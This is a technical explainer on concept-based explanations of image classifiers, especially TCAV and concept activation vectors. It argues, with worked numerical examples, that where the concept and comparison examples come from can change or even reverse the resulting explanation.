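# Concept-based explanations of neural networks and the source of their concept examples

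## How human-chosen examples become an explanation of a network

A concept-based explanation describes what a neural network responds to in terms that a person has chosen, such as "striped", "bed" or "wooden". Whoever wants the explanation defines each term with a set of examples, usually photographs. The network processes these examples, and the internal activity they produce represents the concept in the rest of the analysis. Researchers built the approach for image classifiers, which score a picture for each class on a fixed list, and later extended it to text and tables.

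The best-known method of this kind is TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) presented it in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* with the example of how much stripes matter when a network classifies a picture as a zebra. Later authors have kept using this example.

### Layers, activations and directions

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers from the previous layer, combines them using weights fixed during training, and produces a new list, called the layer's activation for that input. In image networks, the numbers form a grid with several channels at each position, which Kim and colleagues flatten into a single list. A layer 14 positions wide and 14 high, with 512 channels, gives an activation of 100,352 numbers.

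A list of $m$ numbers is also a point in a space of $m$ dimensions. If the layer responds similarly to two pictures, their points lie close together. A direction in this space specifies the proportions in which the $m$ numbers change. The simplest directions change only one number, the output of a single neuron. Most directions combine many neurons, and Kim and colleagues relied on earlier findings that such combinations often have a meaning a person can recognise. They describe the task as translating between the space of the network's numbers and a space of human concepts, and they do not expect the translation to be complete.

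A gradient links activations to the network's answers. Input $x$ produces the activation $f_l(x)$ at layer $l$. The later layers turn this activation into a score for each class, called a logit, and the network then converts the logits into probabilities. The function $h_{l,k}$ computes the logit for class $k$ from the activation. Its gradient $\nabla h_{l,k}$ lists, for each of the activation's $m$ numbers, how fast the logit changes when that number increases slightly.

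### What a heat map leaves open

Before concept-based methods, most explanations of image classifiers were in terms of pixels. A saliency map is a heat map of the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel. Layer-wise relevance propagation also produces a heat map, by distributing the final score backwards through the layers until every pixel has a share and the shares add up to the score. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes this method in detail.

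Heat maps can be very informative when a feature occupies its own area of the image. Delzer and Bender give the example of a classifier that separates portraits of smiling and unsmiling faces. The portraits have a watermark in one corner that tends to be bolder on the smiling faces. The heat maps highlight the watermark, so readers can see the problem without needing a concept.

If a saliency map highlights a zebra's flank, the network may be responding to the stripes, the contrast of black and white, or the outline of the body, since all of these share the same pixels. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) describe this as the difference between "where" and "what", since even an accurate saliency map gives only the location. Delzer and Bender raise the same difficulty for features that spread over the whole picture, such as a background texture or a colour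 cast. Kim and colleagues also object that each map covers only one picture, so a person must look through many maps to reach a conclusion about a class, and that the person cannot choose which concept the map will pick up.

Kim and colleagues also tested how well people read such maps. They made a dataset of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, and trained four networks on versions with different shares of the captions replaced by random words. Testing the networks on pictures without captions showed roughly whether each relied on the picture or the caption. Fifty people recruited online then saw saliency maps from two of these networks and rated how important the picture and the caption were. They correctly identified the more important one only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and were very confident in wrong answers about as often as in right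 ones. This was one small experiment with an artificial task, and it tested particular maps from 2017, not every later kind. But it gave the researchers good reason to look for an explanation that names the feature.

### From striped photographs to a TCAV score

The method starts with a concept set of pictures that show the concept, such as photographs of striped things, and a comparison set of pictures that don't. Concept sets can be small. Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine in one case, and concepts in Broden, a widely used labelled collection, have about 50 examples on average, according to *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025).

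Authors differ on where the comparison set should come from. Kim and colleagues ask only for "a set of random photos". Wenkmann and Garreau draw it uniformly from the network's training set, and Nicolson and colleagues specify random images from the same distribution. Kim and colleagues also describe a variant, the relative CAV, in which the comparison set for stripes consists of dotted and meshed textures. The resulting direction captures what separates stripes from other patterns, a narrower distinction than the one between striped things and photographs in general. The meaning of "striped" in an explanation therefore depends on the comparison set, which the reader may never see.

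Next, both collections go through the network, and the analyst records the activation of every picture at one chosen layer. A linear classifier learns to tell the two groups of points apart. It finds a weight vector $v$ and an offset $b$ such that, as far as possible,

$$v \cdot f_l(x) + b > 0$$

for pictures in the concept set and not for the others. The boundary between the two sides is a flat surface, a hyperplane, and $v$ is its normal, the direction that crosses it at a right angle towards the concept examples. This normal, scaled to length one, is the concept activation vector or CAV, written $v_C^l$ for concept $C$ at layer $l$. The separation is seldom perfect. Nicolson and colleagues put the usual accuracy of these classifiers at 80 to 95%.

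So far the class "zebra" has played no part. It enters with the directional derivative, which gives the change in the zebra score when the activation of a zebra picture moves a very small distance $\epsilon$ along the CAV:

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x) + \epsilon\, v_C^l\big) - h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big)}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big) \cdot v_C^l .$$

Kim and colleagues call this number the conceptual sensitivity. For example, if a layer outputs only two numbers, the gradient for one zebra photograph might be $(3, 1)$ and the CAV for "striped" might be $(0.8, -0.6)$. The sensitivity is then $3 \times 0.8 - 1 \times 0.6 = 1.8$. It is positive, so a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score for this photograph.

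The TCAV score gathers the results over a whole class. With $X_k$ for the set of inputs of class $k$,

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k,l} = \frac{\big|\{x \in X_k : S_{C,k,l}(x) > 0\}\big|}{|X_k|} .$$

If the sensitivity is positive for 90 of 100 zebra photographs, the score is 0.9. A score near 1 means that moving towards the concept almost always raises the network's output for the class. A score near 0 means that it almost never does, and a score of 0.5 means that there is no consistent effect.

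At the last hidden layer, the class score is usually a weighted sum of the activations, so the gradient and the sensitivity are the same for every picture. Because the TCAV score ignores the size of the sensitivities, it can then only be 0 or 1, and even a meaningless direction can get a perfect score.

### Testing a score against chance

Kim and colleagues saw a version of this danger. A classifier will return some direction for any two sets of pictures, including two random ones. They therefore repeat the whole procedure, typically 500 times, each time with a fresh batch of random pictures as the comparison set. A two-sided t-test then checks whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5, at half the usual significance threshold because they correct for two hypotheses. A direction that owes everything to the draw of pictures should give high scores in some runs and low scores in others.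 (Nicolson and colleagues describe the test a little differently, as a comparison between the scores of the concept and those of random vectors.)

In the zebra example, "dotted" scored high for zebras in at least one middle layer of GoogLeNet, a well-known image classifier, but it failed the test. In the layers that passed, "striped" was always the most important of the patterns.

This test is narrow, because only the comparison set changes from run to run. All 500 runs use the same striped photographs. If those photographs also share something else, such as a white studio background, the scores can agree closely across runs but reflect the background rather than the stripes. Statistical significance rules out an accident in the sampling of comparison pictures, but it doesn't establish that the concept set represents the labelled concept.

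Repeating TCAV does not always stabilize its score either. Wenkmann and Garreau proved that the variance of a CAV shrinks roughly as $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random examples, and confirmed this in experiments with images, text, tables and mixed data. But when sensitivities are close to zero, a tiny change in the CAV flips their sign and changes whether they count toward the score, which may then be 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) replace this yes-or-no count with a gradual one, $\Phi(\alpha S)$, where $S$ is the sensitivity, $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve and $\alpha$ sets its steepness. A sensitivity near zero then counts as about one half. They also question dividing the available pictures among many runs, since one CAV trained on all the pictures is more stable than any CAV trained on a small batch. These changes address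 random variation, but a stable CAV can still point in the wrong direction.

### Other ways to estimate the vector

The normal of a classifier's boundary is only one possible CAV. The original software fits a linear support vector machine, which finds the boundary with the widest margin between the groups, and logistic regression is a common substitute. A simpler estimate, without a classifier, subtracts the average activation of the comparison set from that of the concept set. Wenkmann and Garreau cite an average speed-up of about 46 times for this method.

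Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) reached the same vector by a different argument in *Navigating Neural Space*. They argue that a classifier is trained for the wrong goal for this purpose. To separate the groups well, its weights must also cancel out variation unrelated to the concept, which the paper calls distractors. Suppose the concept shifts activations along the horizontal axis while unrelated noise stretches both groups along a diagonal. The best separating direction tilts away from the horizontal to avoid the noise. With noise at 45 degrees and little other variation, the tilt approaches 45 degrees.

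Their alternative, the pattern CAV, reverses the regression. Instead of predicting the label from the activation, it predicts each number in the activation from the label, which leads to

$$v_{\text{pat}} = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(a, y)}{\mathrm{var}(y)},$$

where $a$ is the activation and $y$ the concept label. For labels with two values this is exactly the difference of means, as a short calculation shows. Let $y = 1$ for the concept set and $y = 0$ for the comparison set, let $p$ be the share of pictures in the concept set, and let $\bar a_1$ and $\bar a_0$ be the average activations of the two sets. The overall average is $\bar a = p\,\bar a_1 + (1-p)\,\bar a_0$, the average label is $p$, and the variance of the label is $p(1-p)$. The covariance is the average of the product minus the product of the averages:

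$$\mathrm{cov}(a,y) = p\,\bar a_1 - p\,\big(p\,\bar a_1 + (1-p)\,\bar a_0\big) = p(1-p)\,(\bar a_1 - \bar a_0).$$

Dividing by $p(1-p)$ leaves $\bar a_1 - \bar a_0$. Labels of $+1$ and $-1$ would give half this vector. Another variant, *FastCAV* (2025), subtracts the average of all pictures from the average of the concept set, which gives $(1-p)(\bar a_1 - \bar a_0)$. The three vectors point the same way and differ only in length. Since a TCAV score depends only on signs, all three give the same score from the same pictures.

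Pahde and colleagues compared the estimates on data in which they had inserted the concept themselves, so that they knew the true direction. The pattern CAV aligned better with that direction at every layer they examined, but the classifier separated the two groups better. They also constructed a two-dimensional example with a model whose output did not depend on the concept. The pattern CAV gave a sensitivity of zero at every noise angle, whereas the sensitivity from the support vector machine changed with the angle. They concluded that the pattern is preferable when the direction is needed, as in TCAV, but that the classifier may be better for deciding whether a picture contains the concept.

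The vector $\bar a_1 - \bar a_0$ contains every average difference between the two sets, including differences the analyst did not intend, and no estimator can remove these. The pattern CAV resists noise that is independent of the label, but a background that appears mainly in the concept set is correlated with the label. Delzer and Bender therefore take both sets from a single class when they want the vector for an unwanted artefact. They warn that the vector would otherwise combine the artefact with the features that properly define the class.

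### Other methods that need labelled concepts

CAVs belong to a family of methods that use a concept dataset, a collection of inputs that people have labelled with concepts. Network Dissection, from 2017, matches individual neurons to such labels to identify, for instance, a neuron that encodes a certain object or texture. This is equivalent to considering only the directions in activation space that change a single neuron's activation. Other methods use groups of neurons, or regions of activation space with curved boundaries.

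One can also leave the inside of the network alone and relate the labels directly to the output. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *UFO*, a framework intended to unify most of these methods, include this as a special case. Let $A(x)$ be the list of zeros and ones that records which concepts people marked in picture $x$, and $F(x)$ the network's scores. The analyst looks for a table of weights $W$ that makes

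$$\sum_{x \in X} \big\| F(x) - W A(x) \big\|$$

as small as possible over the concept dataset $X$, under a penalty that forces the weights of most concepts to zero. In their main experiments 16 concepts remain, because people cannot reason with hundreds. The result reads like a recipe: the score for "bedroom" rises with "bed" and "pillow". It is easy to read, but it records a correlation between human labels and outputs, and the network's activations do not enter it at all. A related method, ELUDE, separates the part of a prediction that the available labels can account for from the part they cannot.

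The post-hoc concept bottleneck model goes further and changes the network. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe the structure as three functions in a row,

$$h \circ \pi_\theta \circ f .$$

Here $f$ is the original network up to some layer, with its weights frozen. The projection $\pi_\theta$, which may consist of CAVs, turns the activation into a short list of concept scores. The final classifier $h$, often a sparse linear one, takes only those scores as input. For example, a bird classifier would first compute scores for "yellow belly" and "black crown" and then predict the species from them. Ordinary concept bottleneck models learn the concepts along with the task and need concept labels for the task's own pictures. Post-hoc models instead get their concept labels from a separate dataset such as Broden or from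 a vision-language model, a network trained on pictures and text that can estimate which concepts a picture contains.

Such a model may classify accurately even if its concepts are meaningless. Schmalwasser and colleagues confirm earlier findings that randomly chosen projections can reach competitive accuracy, and they give a construction that shows how. If the activations have $d$ numbers but vary in only $m$ independent ways, then $m$ or more random mixtures of those numbers almost always retain all the information. The final classifier can then recover the original activation and classify as the old network did. Labelling each mixture with the name of a bird's body part would not change the accuracy, even though the labels would be meaningless. Accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a bottleneck contains the concepts on its labels.

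### What an explanation may be claiming

"The network uses stripes to identify zebras" is a natural way to report a high TCAV score, but it can express claims that differ greatly in strength and need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the concept can be read from the activations. Researchers test this by measuring the linear classifier's accuracy on pictures it has not seen. Kim and colleagues used these accuracies to estimate where in a network concepts become available. Colours were readable almost everywhere, while objects and people became more readable in later layers. But information can be present without having any effect. For example, a classifier can detect red from an early layer that keeps the colour of every pixel, even if nothing later in the network depends on colour.

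A stronger claim is that the network's output is sensitive to the concept, which TCAV measures. Schnoor and colleagues treat this sensitivity as the answer to whether the concept is "used" for the prediction. That is rather generous, because the directional derivative describes a small hypothetical step from a real activation, and the activations of real pictures may hardly vary in that direction. The derivative can also be positive because of another concept. If the "striped" vector points slightly towards "grassland", and grassland raises the zebra score, TCAV will attribute that effect to stripes.

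The strongest claim is that the network computes its answer through the concept. On the way from picture to score, some internal quantity would have to correspond to stripes, and the score for actual zebras would have to depend on it. Neither a readable concept nor a positive slope establishes this. More direct evidence requires an intervention. Delzer and Bender describe one that engineers use to correct networks that depend on an artefact. For a CAV $v$ of length one and an activation $a$, it computes

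$$a' = (I - v v^\top)\,a + v v^\top z,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $z$ is the average activation of inputs without the concept. The operation sets the component along $v$ to its average value for such inputs and leaves everything else in place. Applied to "striped", it could serve as a test: if the network still identifies zebras just as well, that direction was not doing the work. A drop in performance would be harder to interpret, since the operation also removes whatever else lies along $v$. Delzer and Bender point out that it preserves good features only when these are nearly at right angles to the unwanted one. Even an intervention is therefore only as good as the vector, and the vector comes from the examples.

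The final classifier of a post-hoc bottleneck computes its answer only from the concept scores. But the bottleneck is a new model, and its computation may differ from the original network's. The random projections also show that a score can be necessary for the answer without representing the concept it is named after.

### Definitions of faithfulness

An explanation is faithful when it agrees with what the network computes. Ramaswamy and colleagues give definitions of faithfulness that differ in strength. They divide the network into a part $f$ that produces features and a part $g$ that turns features into outputs. The explanation replaces $g$ with $h_{\text{conc}}$, which maps features to concept scores, followed by $h_{\text{pred}}$, which maps concept scores to outputs.

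The strictest definition requires the explanation to give the same output as the network for every possible input. One way to satisfy it is to have $h_{\text{pred}} \circ h_{\text{conc}} = g$. The set of all possible images is not available, so nobody can check or optimise this requirement directly, and Ramaswamy and colleagues set it aside as intractable.

A weaker definition requires the full outputs to match on the concept dataset only. The analyst then minimises

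$$\sum_{x \in X} \big\| g(f(x)) - h_{\text{pred}}(h_{\text{conc}}(f(x))) \big\| ,$$

where $X$ contains just the labelled pictures. The weakest definition keeps the same pictures but asks for less: the explanation must reproduce the class that the network predicts, and the remaining scores may differ. Ramaswamy and colleagues think this might satisfy an ordinary user who wants to understand one prediction, while a developer who is looking for faults would want the full scores.

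These definitions of faithfulness differ widely in practice, so two authors who both call an explanation faithful may mean quite different things. One experiment used continuous concept scores to explain a scene classifier's outputs for 20 detailed classes. The average distance between the explanation's outputs and the network's was 2.20 when the explanation was fitted to the full outputs, and 23.80 when it was fitted to the predicted class alone.

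Except under the strictest definition, faithfulness is always relative to a set of pictures. A good fit on the concept dataset extends to the target distribution, the inputs whose predictions someone wants to understand, only if the two are sufficiently alike. The fit also measures only whether outputs match. A different computation could produce the same outputs, so even a perfect fit on every available picture would not prove that the network computes through the concepts.

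Schmalwasser and colleagues use the word in another sense. For them the concept projection of a bottleneck model is faithful if it minimises the expected error between the predicted concepts and the true ones, over the inputs of the task:

$$\arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,c)\sim P_{\text{task}}}\big(\mathcal{L}(\pi_\theta(f(x)), c)\big),$$

where $c$ lists the concepts truly present in $x$, $P_{\text{task}}$ is the distribution of the task's inputs with their concepts, and $\mathcal{L}$ is a measure of error. This compares the concept scores with the contents of the picture. It makes no comparison with the original network's answers, so a projection could detect stripes flawlessly in a network that ignores stripes.

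### The original promise

Kim and colleagues presented the freedom to choose examples as a main attraction of their method. They write in the introduction that concepts are "not constrained to input features or training data" and that people can define them with their own new data. In the methods section, they call this the key benefit of the strategy. They write in the conclusion that concepts "do not need to be known at training time" and that an analyst can specify them afterwards through a set of examples.

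The promise is that the concept need not have been a label during training and that the example pictures may come from outside the training data. An analyst could, for instance, mark the striped pictures in the network's own training set and test for stripes, even though the network never had such a label. Using outside pictures carries more risk. The layer still produces activations for unfamiliar pictures, and the classifier will still find a direction, whether or not that direction has much to do with the pictures the network normally handles. Kim and colleagues do not claim that every source would give the same result, and later researchers found that the same concept can yield quite different vectors when its examples come from different datasets.

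Their experiments provide little evidence about this second part. For the two standard image classifiers, they took concepts from Broden, a collection of faces, ImageNet (the kind of data those networks were trained on) and a search engine, but didn't compare the sources. In the captioned-picture experiment, they knew roughly what each network depended on, and the TCAV scores closely matched it, but they had built the concept sets from the classes' own images and captions. By 2023, Ramaswamy and colleagues had defined the concept dataset as one that should be "similar to the training dataset".

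## The theory: why the source of the examples matters

An earlier paper from the same group, *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, also advises matching concept examples to the training data and explains why. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained one scene classifier with two different concept datasets and got very different explanations. They therefore recommended a concept dataset whose distribution is "similar", though not necessarily identical, to that of the network's training data. They admitted that even a similar dataset is hard to get. Few large image collections have concept labels, and until then researchers had chosen collections almost entirely by whether they had such labels.

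The same paper also supports a different requirement. Because the explanations changed with the concept dataset, Ramaswamy and colleagues concluded that an explanation is usable only for images from that dataset's distribution. An analyst who accepts this has to find concept examples that resemble the target distribution, and the training data play no direct part in that choice.

The requirements to match the training distribution and the target distribution coincide as long as a network is used on the kind of input it was trained on. But suppose a wildlife classifier was trained on tourists' daylight photographs and now processes infrared pictures from camera traps. The analyst then needs concept examples in daylight colours to match the training distribution and infrared ones to match the target distribution.

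Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili (2021), in *Cause and Effect*, ask for inputs like those the network will face in use, but in a separate unlabelled set rather than in the concept examples. Their method trains a concept detector on a labelled concept set, then compares the detector's outputs with the network's on the unlabelled "distribution sample set". If the detector finds a stethoscope in every picture that the network classifies as a physician, they call the stethoscope necessary for that class. The distribution sample set has to represent the likely inputs, so pictures of physicians repairing cars in a garage, for example, should not dominate it unless the network will receive many such pictures. The set need not come from the original training data, as long as it is representative.

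They set no such condition for the concept set itself. They suggest that any set of clinic pictures could define "clinic". In their controlled experiments, they made concept examples by shuffling the pixels of a picture and then adding a colour or a caption, which produced images clearly unlike training data. Their requirement therefore applies to the inputs at which an analyst studies the network, such as the zebra photographs in TCAV, and does not restrict the source of the concept examples.

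Other authors are more permissive. Kim and colleagues set no limit on where the examples come from, and *Concept Activation Vectors for Generating User-Defined 3D Shapes* (2022) takes a middle position. Its network is an autoencoder, which compresses a shape into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the shape from it. Concept examples usually come from held-out data with the same distribution as the training shapes, but shapes that only resemble the training data can also give useful activations.

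### A direction from one place and a gradient from another

A TCAV sensitivity is the dot product of a CAV, computed from the concept and comparison sets, and a gradient, computed from pictures of the class. This product makes sense only if the CAV's direction means the same thing in both groups of pictures.

This condition can be written out. Let $\delta(x)$ be the change in a layer's activation when someone adds stripes to picture $x$ and leaves everything else alone. For a zebra photograph $z$, the analyst would like to know

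$$\nabla h(f(z)) \cdot \delta(z),$$

which is roughly what the stripes contribute to the zebra score of that photograph. (The subscripts for layer and class are left out here.) The analyst does not have $\delta(z)$ and substitutes a direction from other pictures. Even if those pictures are ideal, so that the CAV equals $\delta(a)$ for a typical concept example $a$, the result is off by

$$\nabla h(f(z)) \cdot \big(\delta(a) - \delta(z)\big).$$

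The error is zero if stripes change the activations of the concept example and the zebra photograph in the same way. It is also zero if the two changes differ only in ways that do not affect the zebra score.

A network may not meet either condition. For example, one neuron might respond to stripes anywhere and another only to stripes inside the outline of an animal. If the later layers use only the second neuron for the zebra score, the gradient is $(0, 1)$. Adding stripes to a picture of an animal raises both outputs, a shift of $(1, 1)$, and the score rises by 1. A texture swatch has no outline, so adding stripes to it produces a shift of $(1, 0)$, and the calculated effect on the zebra score is 0. The analyst would conclude that stripes do not matter, even though the swatches show only stripes.

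Unfamiliar inputs make such differences more likely. Training changes a network's weights only in response to errors on training inputs, so how the network arranges the activations of very different inputs is a by-product. A linear classifier may still use these activations to separate striped from plain examples with high accuracy, and the CAV will look as trustworthy as any other. Schmalwasser and colleagues likewise argue that in post-hoc concept bottleneck models, a shift in the geometry of the activations between two datasets can invalidate what the projection learned on one of them, even if the concept means the same thing in both.

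By this argument, the target distribution matters more than the training distribution. The gradient describes how the network behaves on the pictures being explained, however unusual they are, and the CAV has to be valid for those pictures. Daylight examples of stripes would not help explain the infrared photographs if the network represents stripes differently in infrared. The training data still matter indirectly, because they shaped the layer that produces the activations.

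Concept examples that isolate the concept can still be useful when they look nothing like the training data. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili trained a network on pictures of dogs and cats that always carried the matching caption. To detect the "dog" caption, they retrained a copy of the network's later layers on shuffled pictures with captions. On intact pictures, this detector recovered the relationship they had built in, with the caption scoring 0.98 out of 1 as a necessary condition for the class "dog". Shuffling had destroyed almost everything in the pictures before the captions were added, so the detector had little besides the captions to learn.

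### A worked example with stripes

In a simple example, a layer's activation has only two numbers, $s$ for stripes and $b$ for an outdoor background. The network computes the zebra score as $0.2s + 1.0b$, so it relies mostly on the background. Within each set of pictures, $s$ and $b$ are independent and normally distributed, each with variance 1. The CAV is the difference of means, as in *ConEx* (2026), a method for producing concept-based heat maps. Every comparison set is centred at $(0, 0)$.

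Three analysts now collect examples of "striped". The first uses texture swatches, which have no particular background, so the centre of this concept set is $(2, 0)$. The second uses striped animals outdoors, with centre $(2, 2)$, and the third uses striped shirts indoors, with centre $(2, -2)$. All three sets contain the same amount of stripes.

Since the comparison set has its centre at the origin, each CAV is the centre of the concept set scaled to length one. For the outdoor animals, the centre $(2, 2)$ has length $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.83$, so the CAV is $(0.71, 0.71)$. The gradient of the zebra score is $(0.2, 1.0)$ everywhere, so the derivative along the CAV is $0.2 \times 0.71 + 1.0 \times 0.71 = 0.85$. The same steps give the other rows.

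| Concept set | Centre $(s, b)$ | CAV | Derivative of the zebra score | AUC on its own data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture swatches | $(2, 0)$ | $(1, 0)$ | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| Striped animals outdoors | $(2, 2)$ | $(0.71, 0.71)$ | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Striped shirts indoors | $(2, -2)$ | $(0.71, -0.71)$ | −0.57 | 0.98 |

The derivatives differ even in sign. Because the gradient is the same for every picture, the TCAV score is 1 for the swatches and the outdoor animals and 0 for the shirts. The analyst who used the shirts would report that stripes always count against "zebra". Repeating the procedure with new comparison pictures would rarely change that result.

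The last column gives the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen concept example scores higher than a randomly chosen comparison example. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. A picture's score is the dot product of its activation and the CAV. For the outdoor animals, the average scores of the two groups are 2.83 apart, and the scores within each group have variance 1. The difference between one score from each group therefore has variance 2, so the AUC is $\Phi(2.83/\sqrt{2}) = \Phi(2) \approx 0.98$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

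The CAVs from the animals and the shirts are at right angles, with a cosine of 0. When the analysts swap data, each CAV gives the striped and comparison pictures the same average score, and its AUC drops to 0.5. An analyst who tests a CAV only on held-out pictures from the same collection would never notice this. The CAV from the swatches points in the correct direction but has the lowest AUC on its own data, because the backgrounds in the other two sets also help separate striped pictures from comparison pictures. Ramaswamy and colleagues found the same combination of high AUC and low cosine with real concept datasets.

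Matching the concept examples to the training data is not enough if the training data also show stripes mainly on animals outdoors. An analyst who matches them will choose the outdoor animals and report 0.85, when the derivative for stripes alone is 0.20. A reader who is told that the network responds to "striped" will expect the derivative for stripes alone, although one could defend 0.85 as the rate at which the score rises along the direction in which striped pictures differ from the rest in this population. Moving from the average comparison picture to the average outdoor animal raises the score by $0.2 \times 2 + 1.0 \times 2 = 2.4$, and stripes account for only 0.4 of this. Real training data contain many correlated concepts of this kind.

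Concept detectors do learn backgrounds in practice. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili took detectors that other researchers had trained on Broden and ran them on the kind of pictures a scene classifier is built for. The detectors for "sheep", "cow" and "elephant" responded most strongly to dirt fields, including a horse race track. Some pictures were among the top results for more than one animal.

They found this by sorting pictures by the detector's output and looking at the extremes. Kim and colleagues had also proposed this check for CAVs. When they sorted pictures of stripes along a CAV for "CEO", pinstripes came first, presumably because the concept examples included suits and ties. In the stripes example, the same check would reveal the problem with the CAV learned from outdoor animals. A plain animal outdoors, at $(0, 2)$, scores 1.41 on this CAV and a striped shirt indoors scores 0, so the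 analyst would see unstriped pictures near the top of a list that should rank pictures by how striped they are.

### The role of the comparison set

In the example, the outdoor animals give a misleading result only because of the comparison set. If that set is instead plain animals outdoors, centred on $(0, 2)$, the difference of means becomes $(2, 2) - (0, 2) = (2, 0)$. The CAV is then $(1, 0)$ and the derivative is 0.20, as with the swatches. Comparing the striped shirts with plain shirts indoors corrects their result in the same way. This is why Delzer and Bender take both sets from a single class when they look for an artefact.

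A random comparison set gives less control because its centre depends on how common each background is in the source. Suppose the network and concept set stay fixed, and the comparison pictures show plain things, some outdoors with $b$ around 2 and the others indoors with $b$ around −2. With equal shares, the centre is at the origin and the outdoor animals give a derivative of 0.85. If 90% of the comparison pictures are outdoors, the centre moves to $(0, 1.6)$ and the derivative falls to 0.39. If only 10% are outdoors, the derivative rises to 0.97.

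Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, derived this dependence in general. Let $\mu_C$ be the average activation in the population from which the concept examples come, and $\mu_0$ the average in the comparison population. The expected difference-of-means CAV, before scaling, is

$$\mathbb{E}[w] = \mu_C - \mu_0 .$$

Any shift in $\mu_0$ therefore shifts the CAV by the same amount in the opposite direction. Schnoor and colleagues call the comparison distribution "rather arbitrary" and say earlier work had largely overlooked its influence. By their definition, it may consist of any inputs without the concept, or even pure noise.

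Some researchers avoid random pictures. *ConEx*, for instance, contrasts image regions that contain the concept with regions that contain other concepts, much as a relative CAV does.

Mixing sources causes a further problem. Suppose the striped pictures come from collection A, perhaps professional photographs on white backgrounds, and the comparison pictures from collection B. With $\mu_C^A$ for the average of the striped pictures and $\mu_0^A$ and $\mu_0^B$ for the averages of unstriped pictures in each collection,

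$$\mu_C^A - \mu_0^B = (\mu_C^A - \mu_0^A) + (\mu_0^A - \mu_0^B).$$

The first bracket is the contrast between striped and unstriped pictures within one collection. The second contains every average difference between the collections and is unrelated to stripes. The CAV includes the second bracket when the comparison set comes from the training distribution and the concept set comes from elsewhere. The second bracket disappears when both sets come from the same collection.

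A well-chosen comparison set cannot correct every mismatch. In the network with the outline-dependent neuron, an analyst could compare striped swatches with plain swatches of the same size and colour, so that only the stripes differ, and would still get the direction $(1, 0)$. But the network responds differently to stripes on animals.

### A bound on the error

With real data, nobody knows the centres or the true directions. Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore use a general guarantee from domain adaptation, the branch of machine-learning theory that studies predictors trained on one dataset and used on another. They apply the guarantee to the concept projection of a post-hoc bottleneck model.

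The argument compares the trained projection with an ideal one. Let $\pi$ be the projection that an analyst has trained on the concept dataset. Among all projections of the same type, let $\pi^*$ be the one with the smallest combined error on the concept dataset and the target inputs. On the target inputs, the error of $\pi$ cannot exceed its disagreement with $\pi^*$ plus the error of $\pi^*$. The analyst cannot measure that disagreement directly. But it can exceed the disagreement on the concept dataset only to the extent that the two collections differ. On the concept dataset, in turn, $\pi$ and $\pi^*$ cannot disagree by more than the sum of their errors. Adding these steps together, with an allowance for finite samples, gives

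$$J_{\text{task}} \;\le\; J_{\text{aux}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\hat d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(X_{\text{task}}, X_{\text{aux}}) + \Omega + \lambda_{\text{ideal}} .$$

On the left, $J_{\text{task}}$ is the average absolute error of the concept scores on the target distribution. $J_{\text{aux}}$ is the corresponding error on the concept dataset, and the analyst can estimate it from held-out labelled examples.

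The divergence $\hat d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ measures how far the two collections differ in ways that could affect a projection's output. The inputs on which two yes-or-no projections disagree may be more common in one collection than in the other. The divergence is twice the largest such difference in frequency for any pair of projections, so it ranges from 0 to 2.

The term $\Omega$ allows for the chance that the available samples are unrepresentative. It depends on the number of samples, the required confidence level and the flexibility of the projection, as measured by its VC dimension. For datasets of equal size and projections of the same type, $\Omega$ is constant, so it does not affect which concept dataset ranks best.

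Finally, $\lambda_{\text{ideal}}$ is the combined error of $\pi^*$ on both collections. If it is large, no single projection works well on both, and more training on the concept dataset will not help. Schmalwasser and colleagues assume that it is negligible because they expect the collections to differ mainly by a covariate shift. Under such a shift, the pictures look different, but the same picture would get the same concept label in either collection, so one labelling rule can be correct for both.

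That step is open to question because the shared rule applies to pictures, whereas a projection receives only their activations. A person may easily tell striped pictures from plain ones even where the network's activations for them overlap. One simple boundary may then fail to match the rule on both collections. The assumption also fails if annotators used different standards, such as counting stools as chairs in one collection but not in the other.

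To estimate the divergence, the analyst trains another classifier, called a domain discriminator, to tell from the activations whether a picture belongs to the concept dataset or the target data. If this classifier has error rate $e$, the estimate is

$$\hat d \approx 2(1 - 2e).$$

A discriminator that can only guess has $e = 0.5$, which gives a divergence of 0, while perfect separation gives 2. The estimate can fall slightly below 0 when the discriminator does worse than guessing. If the discriminator is too weak to detect a real difference, the estimate will be too low. The estimate is especially practical because the target pictures need no concept labels. In experiments with known concepts, it closely tracked the actual errors.

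The stripes example gives values for these terms. Suppose the analyst trains on the outdoor animals, applies the result to the indoor shirts, and counts a picture as striped if it lies beyond the midpoint between the two groups. Half of each dataset consists of concept examples, and the samples are so large that $\Omega$ is close to zero. The error on the analyst's own data is 0.08. The best discriminator uses only the background and is wrong 26% of the time, because the comparison halves of the two datasets are identical, so the divergence is 0.95. The best shared boundary uses only stripes and misclassifies 16% of each dataset, so $\lambda_{\text{ideal}}$ is 0.32, which is not negligible. The bound is $0.08 + 0.48 + 0.32$, or about 0.87 (the terms shown are rounded), and the actual error on the shirts is 0.50.

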